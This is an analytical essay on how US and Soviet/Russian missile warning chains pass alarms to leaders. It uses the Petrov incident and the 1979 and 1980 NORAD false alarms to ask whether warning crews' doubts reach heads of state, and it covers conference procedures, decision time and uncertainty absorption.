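# Do leaders inherit the doubts of missile warning crews?

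## How a missile warning reaches a head of state

A missile warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that a state uses to try to detect a missile attack before the warheads land. The United States and Russia each have one, linked to a procedure for asking the head of state whether to fire nuclear weapons in response. Both systems have produced false alarms. In the best-known case, in September 1983, a Soviet computer reported several American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control center that night, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He was right, and people have cited him ever since as proof that a person in the chain will catch a computer's mistake.

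Petrov belonged to a *warning crew*, the duty officers who watch the sensor displays and make the first judgement of an alarm. Before a warning reaches a head of state, computers and several layers of officers turn it into an *attack assessment*, the official judgement of whether the country is under missile attack and on what scale. The leader then has to *ratify* that judgement (accept it as true and act on it) or decline to. Petrov's case is not evidence that a leader would have the same doubt, because a leader's response depends heavily on what information arrives and how fast.

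### From the sensor to the president

The fullest public description of the American warning chain is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee after a faulty chip caused two false alarms in one week. Satellites first detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars can then detect the missile itself, within minutes of launch if it came from a submarine and several minutes later if it is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so a single fault or odd natural event should not cause a false detection by both kinds of sensor. Specialists call this cross-check dual phenomenology.

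In 1980 the data went to four command posts. One belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that issues attack assessments for North America. The others were the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces, the Pentagon's command center, and that center's backup in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar watching for submarine-launched missiles fed all four posts directly, but every other sensor reported to NORAD alone, which passed on its analysis. Officers outside NORAD could therefore check some of the warning information against data straight from the sensors, but for the rest they had only NORAD's analysis.

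The four posts began a conference call when something looked threatening or merely ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater describe three kinds of call, each more serious than the last.

| Call | Who takes part | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluate the sensor data until the NORAD commander judges that a threat is present or absent |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the nature of the threat and take first steps to protect the forces |
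| Missile Attack Conference | All senior personnel, including the president | Deal with a threat that persists |

As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

A White House notification table of 16 February 1977, which the National Security Archive, a research group, has put online, gives the rule for moving from a Threat Assessment Conference to a Missile Attack Conference. NORAD gave a possible attack a *confidence level*, such as no, medium or high. A medium or high level required the move "immediately." For calls below a Missile Attack Conference, the table's entry on connecting the president reads "Not Applicable."

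Even at the top level, the procedure put the national security adviser on the line and added the president only if the senior person already in the conference asked. The Pentagon rehearsed this step in no-notice exercises named Ivory Item. According to a National Security Archive history of the exercises, the "senior conferee" likewise decided whether the situation required the president.

A great deal depended on one word and one person's request. The table doesn't give a probability for "medium" or list the evidence that would justify it. Under the written rule, a NORAD commander could have given that rating with serious doubts or hardly any.

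Under the same table, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser could also have the president connected to several emergency calls outside this ladder. One of these, code-named NUCFLASH, was for an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained missile launch. A president could in principle have heard about a launch while it was still unexplained, before NORAD had declared it an attack.

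Newer official descriptions keep the same outline but leave the thresholds unclear. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The instruction divides warning into three jobs: detection (telling a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens US interests) and notification (sending the results to command centers). It states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated." The NORAD commander still makes the assessment for North America. But the conferences are called "National Event" and "National Threat," and one line refers to events "assessed as YES," so the 1977 ratings may no longer be in use. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use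 It*, still write that a "medium or high confidence" warning brings in the president, but their paper is an essay, not an official document.

The 2011 instruction also repeatedly requires that warning information for the president be "unambiguous." It allows more false reports in exchange for speed when short-range missiles are aimed at forces abroad, but not when the attack is on North America. Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded, and that basing decisions on the opposite assumption is likely to be "misleading if not delusional." Officers who take the requirement seriously also have a reason to settle their doubts before they report.

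*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study ordered by Congress, lists three checks against a false alarm. Human analysts interpret the data and weigh the international situation, two independent kinds of sensor have to agree, and a conference compares the sources. Advisers will probably have conferred before anyone connects the president, who in the most urgent case would likely get the assessment by voice or video link. On this description, the official assessment already includes part of Petrov's reasoning, because analysts consider whether an attack makes sense at the time before the president is told of one.

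### The clock

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to Hart and Goldwater, and a submarine-launched missile can take less. This flight time limits how long a leader has to decide whether to *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Launch on warning mainly concerns ICBMs in fixed silos, which cannot move out of the way. Submarines on patrol can survive an attack and fire later.

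Chambers and colleagues describe the president's share of the time only as "a limited number of minutes." Firmer numbers come from outside analysts and from recollection:

- Falcone and colleagues subtract a launch sequence of at least five minutes from the 30, which leaves 25 for detection, assessment, reaching the president and the decision.
- Bruce Blair, a former ICBM launch officer, put the president's own share at 10 minutes at most, as The Japan Times (2017) reported.
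- Zbigniew Brzezinski, national security adviser to President Carter, understood it to be three to seven minutes, according to a later account of a false alarm that the National Security Archive reproduces.

Subtracting Blair's ten minutes and a five-minute launch sequence leaves about 15 minutes for the sensors, the crews and the conferences. The few recorded timings are shorter than that. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980), Brzezinski's military assistant, noted that he was on one such call within a minute of its start. The call ended after five minutes, when officers had established that the Soviet missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. In another case, a false alarm of a mass raid, the conference dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm, according to an official account published by the National Security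 Archive. In both cases good evidence against an attack arrived early. An alarm with mixed evidence could take longer to resolve, and a submarine-launched attack would leave less time to do so.

Analysts disagree about how far the deadline binds a president. Chambers and colleagues point out that presidents can take as long as they like, and that under several administrations US policy has been to keep the option of launching on warning without relying on it. They argue that a president would have little reason to hurry if only a few missiles seemed to be coming, because hundreds of ICBMs would remain, along with the bombers and submarines. They think the pressure would be strong only in a massive strike on the nuclear forces that looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely improbable. Falcone and colleagues answer that having the option at all narrows the president's choice,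 because letting it lapse is also a decision, with strategic and political drawbacks.

This disagreement goes back to the Cold War. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the science adviser Richard Garwin thought launch on warning would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Chambers and colleagues are persuasive about small attacks, but their argument is less reassuring about errors than it looks, because a false alarm can show any number of missiles. The mass-raid alarm showed the kind of attack that they concede would put a president under pressure.

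### The Soviet and Russian chain

Much less is public about the Soviet procedure. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) pieced it together largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 1983 an alarm from the satellite control center went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defense Forces and then to the General Staff. The system also labeled the threat, for example as "a single target," "a group of targets" or "a massive launch."

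Some alarms apparently went all the way up automatically, and the officers' evaluation followed. Podvig thinks this happened in Petrov's case, with the alarm reaching the General Staff before Petrov's judgement that it was false. If so, the crew's doubt did not delay the alarm. Podvig (2022), in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?*, is nonetheless certain that one of the layers above Petrov would have recognized the alarm as false.

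Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a conference call over a secure network named Kavkaz. Podvig believes that the call had to include the general secretary (today the president), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use their Cheget terminals, the Russian "nuclear suitcases," to send what he calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the system physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command makes it able to, but does not itself launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

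The best evidence for that last step comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. In handwritten notes published in *Does Russia have a launch-on-warning posture?* (Podvig, 2019), Khromov wrote that the order to retaliate could come only after the first explosions. He also clarified that American writers use "launch under attack" for firing on sensor data alone, while the Soviet option usually given that name required some warheads to have landed. Podvig attributes this caution to geography, because the Soviet Union had no forward radars that could detect missiles early enough to give its leaders time.

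Other sources describe the system differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an older overview, describes both the Soviet and the Russian systems as relying on launch on warning, with permission to fire obtainable within 10 minutes. Dvorkin (2015) saw no reason to believe that current strategies had abandoned launch-on-warning strikes. In its published 2020 doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version adds a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig accepts that this wording allows launch on warning but doubts that it is the preferred option, since the geography has not changed. His account of the Soviet period is better supported because it rests on an insider's written testimony, but he writes that "we don't really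 know" what present practice is.

It is also unclear whether a Russian leader would see any of the warning data on a screen or have only the word of the officers on the call. Podvig describes the Cheget as a terminal for sending a command.

If Podvig is right, Soviet and American leaders face different decisions in the first minutes after a warning. A Soviet leader who believed a false alarm would have taken a step that did not have to lead to a launch, and Podvig thinks the threshold for taking it was fairly low. An American president who launches on a false warning cannot call the missiles back.

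### What it would mean for doubt to carry over

*Automation bias* is following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Falcone and colleagues argue that warning operators might be prone to it because real attacks are so rare. A system reporting "no attack" is right day after day, so operators come to think it more accurate than it is. They expect the effect to grow as operators move further from the original data, but they report no measurements of their own.

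*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Petrov did not commit it, since his computer was wrong.

*Deference* means accepting a verdict because of its source, without checking it independently. The source can be a person or a machine, and deference can be reasonable. A president is deferring if they believe the NORAD commander because the commander has sensors, staff and training that a president lacks. Whether that is a mistake depends on how reliable NORAD is and whether the president could have checked.

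The claim that a warning crew's doubt "carries over" to the leader could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Inheriting doubt could mean being told about it, as when an officer notices that the radars have detected nothing and the president hears about it. The 1977 rules leave less room for such reports than one might expect. Strong doubt at NORAD would protect the president by keeping the rating below medium, which would prevent the call. Any call that did come would be from people whose doubts had not been strong enough to stop it.

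Inheriting doubt could mean sharing a *habit*, so that the leader tends to question alarms as a good crew does. Crews deal with false indications as part of the job and know how their equipment fails. A president may never have experienced an alarm and would have to get the habit elsewhere, perhaps from training or a general distrust of computers.

The leader could also have doubts of his or her own. A president who spoke to Moscow that morning, or who cannot see what Russia would gain from attacking, might disbelieve a high-confidence assessment that came with no dissent. Staff cannot filter out these doubts because they start with the leader. But a leader who already expects an attack may believe a weak warning.

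## What made warning crews doubt, and when they did not

Petrov is the best-known example of a warning officer who doubted an alarm. Almost everything on record about his doubt comes from interviews he gave after the story came out in the 1990s, and the interviews don't agree on every point.

### Petrov's reasons

Early on 26 September 1983, a launch warning began to flash at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control center southwest of Moscow. It showed one missile coming from the United States, then four more. Chatham House, a London research institute, has reconstructed what Petrov checked. Readings from other satellites in the same system, called Oko ("eye"), matched the first warning. Poor weather prevented a visual check. The console displayed a "3," the highest grade of reliability.

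Petrov first became suspicious because of that grade, which the system should not have been able to reach in those conditions. An officer who knew less about the system would probably have trusted a top grade. Petrov was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he had good reason to distrust the system. According to Chatham House, the Soviet Union had rushed Oko into service only the year before, and 12 of its satellites had already failed.

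Petrov also thought the attack looked wrong. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, but the alarm was for only five, all seemingly from one base. He told Maine's Sun Journal that relations with Washington could hardly have been worse, but that to launch such an attack "one would have to be completely crazy."

Petrov's doubt was reasonable because five missiles were a poor match for the attack he had trained for, but they did not rule out an attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that even one missile can look like the start of a large attack, because a warhead exploding at high altitude could blind the radars that would have detected the rest.

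Petrov's reasons supposedly also included the lack of confirmation from ground radar, but this was weak evidence when he made his judgement. Forden and colleagues point out that satellites would detect an ICBM launched from the United States tens of minutes before it rose above the horizon of the Russian radars. Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, so the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real. A continued lack of radar detections could have settled the question later for the officers above him.

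Later assessments blamed sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors. The Soviet designers had tried to prevent this. According to Forden and colleagues, each satellite viewed the American missile fields from the side, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of sunlit cloud. This reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. A second set of satellites in a different kind of orbit would be much less likely to pick up the same reflection at the same moment. Agreement among satellites of one type is therefore weaker evidence of a launch than agreement between two types, and that night it wrongly supported the alarm Petrov had to judge.

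None of this made Petrov certain that the alarm was false. He later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50," and told the *Washington Post*, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Yet according to the Sun Journal, he told his superiors "in a firm voice" that the alarm was false. If both recollections are accurate, Petrov himself was the first to leave his doubt out of the report.

### What the call upward did

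In popular accounts, Petrov alone kept a computer's false alarm from starting a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) says "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a Soviet launch. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) says the alarm "nearly led to nuclear war."

Petrov did call his superiors about the alarm, however, and he was not the last check on it. They had probably received the computer's alarm already, so his call gave them a second report that contradicted the first. How much weight they gave his call is unknown. Podvig doubts that Petrov averted a war but thinks the call took courage, because the system's designers were especially proud that computers did the assessing. He adds that nobody can know what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or kept quiet, and that Petrov couldn't know either.

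PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) gives a much harsher Russian account. It relies on Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the chain for ordering a response. In this account, Petrov's duty was to report the alarm, and the main warning center above him was responsible for analyzing it. But Chatham House writes that Petrov was responsible for verifying the warning.

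The PIR Center article is right to question Petrov's interviews. In some he said that he was forbidden to use what the operators at the visual monitors told him, and in others that their failure to see a missile helped him decide. The article is less convincing when it calls the night "an ordinary routine moment," since Lata also says that the event "completely surprised" officers who had no experience of the new system. Officers that inexperienced could well have passed on an unfamiliar alarm without comment.

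Petrov had some freedom to think before reporting a strike. In a 2013 BBC interview quoted by the AI Incident Database, he said that no rule limited how long the crew could take. But he also knew that each second he used left the leadership with less time.

### A drill that looked like an attack

Petrov's argument about numbers would not have helped the American crews who faced the mass-raid alarm of 9 November 1979. The alarm came from a test of new warning software at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulation of World War III on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The simulated attack somehow reached the live displays, and a four-month investigation did not establish how. In a March 1980 letter, since published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, reported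 that his staff could not reproduce the failure or say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The scenario was designed to resemble a Soviet attack. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the operators had seen false warnings before, but none with the pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missile silos. The alarm also appeared at more than one site, which made a local fault seem unlikely.

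A comparison with the sensors exposed the false alarm. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the sequence in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded through the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*. The staff at Cheyenne Mountain did not immediately recognize the display as false, and began to alert the forces. But the Pentagon's command center and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs, had direct feeds from some of the sensors. Officers there noticed within 60 seconds that the picture did not fit the sensor data, and inconsistencies were emerging at NORAD after about a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected no missiles or launches.

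Forden and colleagues write that the mistake was discovered only when "U.S. leaders" viewed the raw satellite data. According to Brown's report, which was written within two weeks of the alarm and is the better source, officers at the command posts discovered it.

Sources conflict over what NORAD itself concluded. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD decided after eight minutes that an "attack was underway." The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports instead that NORAD took eight minutes to state its confidence that *no* strategic attack was under way. Brown said the threat was dismissed in under six minutes. The headline seems to have dropped the word "no" by accident, so it would be a mistake to use it as evidence that NORAD believed an attack was under way.

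*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) records that NORAD's briefers told Senator Hart that almost from the outset their officers had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning. The briefers had a motive to say so, because Hart was asking why nobody had told the president. Brown also wanted to show that the system had worked. Still, the timings support a moderate version of the claim, that the crews at Cheyenne Mountain believed the display, or at least could not reject it, for about a minute and then had growing reasons to doubt it.

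Meanwhile, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft meant to carry the president in a nuclear war took off without him. Defense officials told reporters the next day that the alert "was taken skeptically" and was not urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). But somebody had already woken Brzezinski, so the alarm had reached a top official despite the skepticism at the command posts.

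### Thirty-three minutes in June 1980

Seven months later, crews found it harder to stop an alarm they doubted. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so it could not see the attack warnings that the other posts were receiving.

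*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from several official documents, which sometimes disagree. Times are in Eastern Daylight Time.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. By Hart and Goldwater's account, SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch. |
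| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines. |
| 02:28 | NORAD gives an "all clear." No sensor has detected anything. |
| 02:29 | With its display clear again, SAC has the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard. |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed. |
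| 02:40 | NORAD judges the information false. |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 02:54 | NORAD issues a formal "NO." |
| 02:57 | The Threat Assessment Conference ends. |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert. |

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that every command post had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Their reasons were that the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real launch, and different posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's talking paper on the incident, *3/6 June False Indications*, also records no detection by any sensor and no alarm at NORAD.

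The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the call from a Missile Display Conference to a Threat Assessment Conference nine minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that this was a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig calls this "way too generous." He sees no reason for either conference and concludes that the officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though they had sensor data that contradicted it.

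Podvig's argument is more convincing. The investigators relied on interviews with people who by then knew the alarm was false, and such people tend to remember having been sure. Officers who were completely sure at 02:40 would have had little need for a formal "NO" at 02:54. It seems more likely that they thought the alarm was false but did not want to make the final decision themselves. The call for senior officers spread the responsibility, but it also set off further action. The Pacific Command launched its aircraft because a Threat Assessment Conference had begun, and the plane stayed up for several hours.

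SAC's behavior is more simply explained by its duty officer's instructions, which were to alert the bombers at *any* indication of a missile attack. Under that rule, the controller's opinion of the display hardly mattered. Hart and Goldwater thought the order prudent because bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse.

Two other incidents show how this worked. On 28 May, displays at SAC and at the Pentagon's backup center had shown 2,020 and 9,000 missiles for about six seconds, and nobody called a conference. On 6 June, NORAD put its computers back into the 3 June configuration to see whether the error would recur. It did, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again within two minutes. NORAD formally rejected the attack about ninety seconds later, but SAC kept its alert going until 17 minutes after the first false display. People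 at NORAD, at least, seem to have known that they were looking for a fault, and SAC's crew had unusually strong grounds to wait and see.

SAC had done something similar before. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962) reports that during the Berlin crisis in late 1961, a false signal at SAC headquarters sent bombers loaded with hydrogen bombs rushing to runways around the world. The alert lasted four minutes, and the bombers never took off.

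### What a crew needs in order to doubt well

The most reliable check on a warning was data that had not passed through the suspect equipment. In 1979 and 1980, the decisive question was whether satellites and radars had detected the missiles on NORAD's display. SAC could check only part of this itself, because it depended on NORAD for the radars that tracked ICBMs. When 2,020 ICBMs appeared at 02:31, both the display and the radar reports that might have corrected it came from NORAD.

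Knowing how a system fails also helps, as Petrov's reading of the "3" suggests. Before November 1979, NORAD's staff had recognized the danger of testing software on the computer that ran the warning system. They had recommended a separate machine, but their request failed for "lack of funds." Familiarity with faults can also do harm. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that false alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me."

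Expectations about what a real attack would look like are less dependable. They helped Petrov, and they should have helped anyone who read on a display in June 1980 that 220 ICBMs had already hit the United States. They didn't help in 1979, because the false attack had been written to look realistic.

Political context can create the same kind of doubt. In October 1960 the new warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. By the usual account, Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of NORAD, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon thought Moscow was unlikely to attack while its leader was there. A president could reason the same way, because doing so takes no knowledge of radar or access to the data. But context can also make a false alarm more believable.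 Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet leadership already feared an American first strike. Chatham House thinks this made the warning more credible than it would have been at a calmer time.

Finally, a crew needs to be allowed to reject a warning. Bruce Blair, who met Petrov, thought it mattered that nobody had trained Petrov to respond to warnings by "checking boxes." American crews did use checklists. Hart and Goldwater saw the case for them, since officers in a real attack would be under enormous tension and would need procedures worked out in advance. But they also asked, without answering, whether any checklist could cover every possible scenario and whether training taught controllers the right balance between the list and their own judgement. Podvig thinks crews defer to the checklist too easily. He suggests that it might have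 helped if one of the options had been "I don't trust this thing," and notes that the officers apparently did not feel able to add it themselves.

SAC made a more modest change after June 1980. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare data directly from the sensors with NORAD's data before alerting the bombers. Questioning a display therefore no longer depended on the officer being unusually brave or well informed.

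Greater distrust of computers does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. The ship's own system had correctly recorded it climbing, so a general distrust of computers would not have saved the airliner. Such distrust might have saved the British Tornado jet that an American Patriot battery shot down during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both of its crew. The battery's system had wrongly classified the jet as a missile, and the operators accepted the classification.

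### Why the famous doubters are a poor sample

Every warning crew known to have doubted a report of a nuclear missile attack on its country was right, but this isn't strong evidence of good judgement, because no such attack has ever taken place. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would also have been right every time. The history of false alarms can show whether crews reject false warnings, but not whether they would recognize a real attack. A crew's doubt is worth little unless the crew can do both.

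Petrov himself put the odds that the attack was real at even. If he was right, an officer who reported "false alarm" in many such situations would be wrong half the time. People remember his judgement as a triumph because the alarm turned out to be false. Had an attack been under way, the same evidence and reasoning would have led him to tell Moscow to ignore it.

The famous cases are also unrepresentative. Petrov's story became public because a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned the incident in the 1990s and Western journalists reported it. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union apparently had a training-tape accident of its own in the 1970s, but no officer is famous for handling it. A crew that believed a false alarm until somebody higher up corrected it would have had little reason to give interviews. If everybody in the chain had believed one, a nuclear war might have followed and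 left no historians to record it.

Ordinary successes are also missing from the record. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment produced a false message perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980. Crews presumably dismissed nearly all of them routinely. The famous cases could therefore make crews look better than they are, because they omit crews who believed false warnings, or make them look worse, because they omit years of competent routine work. We cannot tell which effect is larger.

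The June 1980 false alarm is better evidence than the one in September 1983. Nobody singled out the 1980 crews for acting heroically. Senators investigated within months, and the investigators had logs and could compare how several command posts responded to the same bad data. They found that doubt was common and arose quickly, but that for half an hour it did little to stop the procedures.

Hart and Goldwater had a different worry about the same night. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the crews decided that the data were false, and they wondered whether the crews could have coped with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. An enemy might introduce such data on purpose. The crews' best evidence of a malfunction was that missile counts jumped about and displays contradicted each other. Podvig points out that an officer trained to keep deliberate deception in mind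 would have to consider that these signs were the opening of an attack.

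## What staff layers remove before the leader hears

A president hears about almost none of the alarms that warning crews deal with, because staff settle them first. This spares the president many interruptions, but also means the president gets no experience of ordinary false alarms.

### How few alarms get through

Most alarms go no further than a Missile Display Conference, the lowest of the three calls. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences of this kind in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, gives NORAD's own totals for seven years.

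| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig reports 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year, fewer than 100 of them on possible threats. These figures fit 1979 but are too low for 1980. Over the whole period, officers held 999 display conferences on possible threats and only six Threat Assessment Conferences, about one for every 167.

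When Marsh wrote in March 1985, nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference, the call that can bring in the president. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how likely a false alarm is to start a war. An appendix says that no such conference is known to have occurred in the United States. None seems to have come to light since, though the government might not announce one.

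Counting the routine conferences makes the filter look more drastic than it was. Officers called them for events that were not threatening or ambiguous launches, or because a change to a sensor's position or settings might cause odd readings. The question of an attack presumably never came up at most of them, so the possible threats are a better starting point.

Possible threats rose from 43 to 255 because, according to Marsh, sensors became more sensitive, the Soviets tested more missiles and the criteria for calling a conference changed. The rise therefore doesn't show that the system was getting worse. Procedure may also explain why no Threat Assessment Conferences took place after 1980. By 1985, according to Marsh, NORAD would probably stop the process if it phoned the sensor site and the site had nothing on its display.

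No comparable conference counts are public for recent years, but crews still have many events to sort through. The U.S. Space Force (2025) reported that its missile warning unit had tracked thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. One squadron reported about 2,700 launches in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Unit that Tracked Iranian Missiles Earns New Honor*.

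First readings can still be badly wrong. In January 2022, early data suggested that a North Korean missile might reach the United States, and the command responsible for defending the country briefly took steps as if it could (Lillis, Starr and Liebermann, *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US*). The missile came down in the sea between Japan and China.

### Two alarms that staff settled

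At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Odom and added him to a Threat Assessment Conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, had registered a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski written the same day, Odom (1979) called it "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

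Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should have opened a NUCFLASH call, which is meant for unexplained launches. That would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it and decided not to. Only one of the three West Coast radars had reported the missile, and the predicted impact time was passing.

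The officer was right, but part of this reasoning would have been dangerous in a real attack. Waiting to see whether a missile lands is a very reliable test, but it uses up the time available to respond. Waiting carried little risk in this case because the predicted impact was in the sea.

Odom was "a little disturbed" by the episode but doubted that calling the president would have helped. The White House switchboard could have connected Carter instantly, he wrote, but Carter would have had "only the uncertain data" and could not have decided anything with confidence. This is a fair argument against asking a president for a decision at that point, but a weaker one against letting a president listen. A president who had heard a few alarms like this one would know how confident people can sound just before an alarm turns out to be false.

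Odom also mentioned an alarm from a few weeks earlier, when another radar reported a track with "high confidence." The track was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit. The confidence referred to the radar's tracking, not to whether anyone was attacking.

In the second case, Soviet forces launched several real missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, on the evening of 14 March 1980, as part of what Hart and Goldwater call troop training. Such launches were not unusual. But the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might come down based on the data so far, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers at NORAD and the Pentagon called the Threat Assessment Conference. It lasted five minutes and ended with the missiles coming down in Kamchatka.

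Odom thought they might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent. His timings show that the forces acted before the conference could reach a judgement. SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the call began, and the president's emergency aircraft started to roll as the call opened. Staff kept the question from the president, but the alarm still affected the forces.

The officers in both cases relied on physical facts they could check within minutes, such as whether a second radar showed the same track and where the missiles were heading, so they did not need to work out what Moscow intended. An alarm that reached the president would probably be one they could not resolve this way.

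### How doubt drops out of a report

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for the loss of doubt when people pass on conclusions instead of the evidence behind them. Weick was still discussing the book's influence in *Evolving Reactions* (2019). March and Simon were writing about organizations in general, so applying the idea to missile warning is an inference, but the warning chain fits their description closely.

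At Mount Hebo the evidence was a set of radar echoes. The radar system turned them into a track, and the track into a report that a submarine had launched a missile that would land at a certain place. Someone with access to the echoes could still have asked whether a different object could have produced them. NORAD has to use such a report to assess whether North America is under attack and to state how confident it is. A president who joined the call after that would hear the assessment and the confidence level but would not see the echoes.

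The president could not easily reopen the question. March and Simon argued that people who receive a conclusion can check whether it is consistent with itself and with what else they have heard, but otherwise have to accept it more or less as it stands. They judge it mainly by how far they trust the sender and what they know of the sender's biases. A president who asks "Are you sure?" can learn something about the officer from the answer, but can't use it to check the track.

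March and Simon also thought that influence in an organization goes to the people who summarize information. The 1977 rule on confidence levels is an unusually clear example. The NORAD commander's choice of word determined whether the call that could bring in the president would begin, though officially the commander was only describing the evidence.

Absorption can remove reasons for alarm as easily as reasons for doubt. An officer who thinks an attack is unlikely but possible may report "no," and everyone above them will then treat an attack as ruled out. Some absorption is unavoidable, because a president could not use raw data from several satellites and radars, especially in ten minutes.

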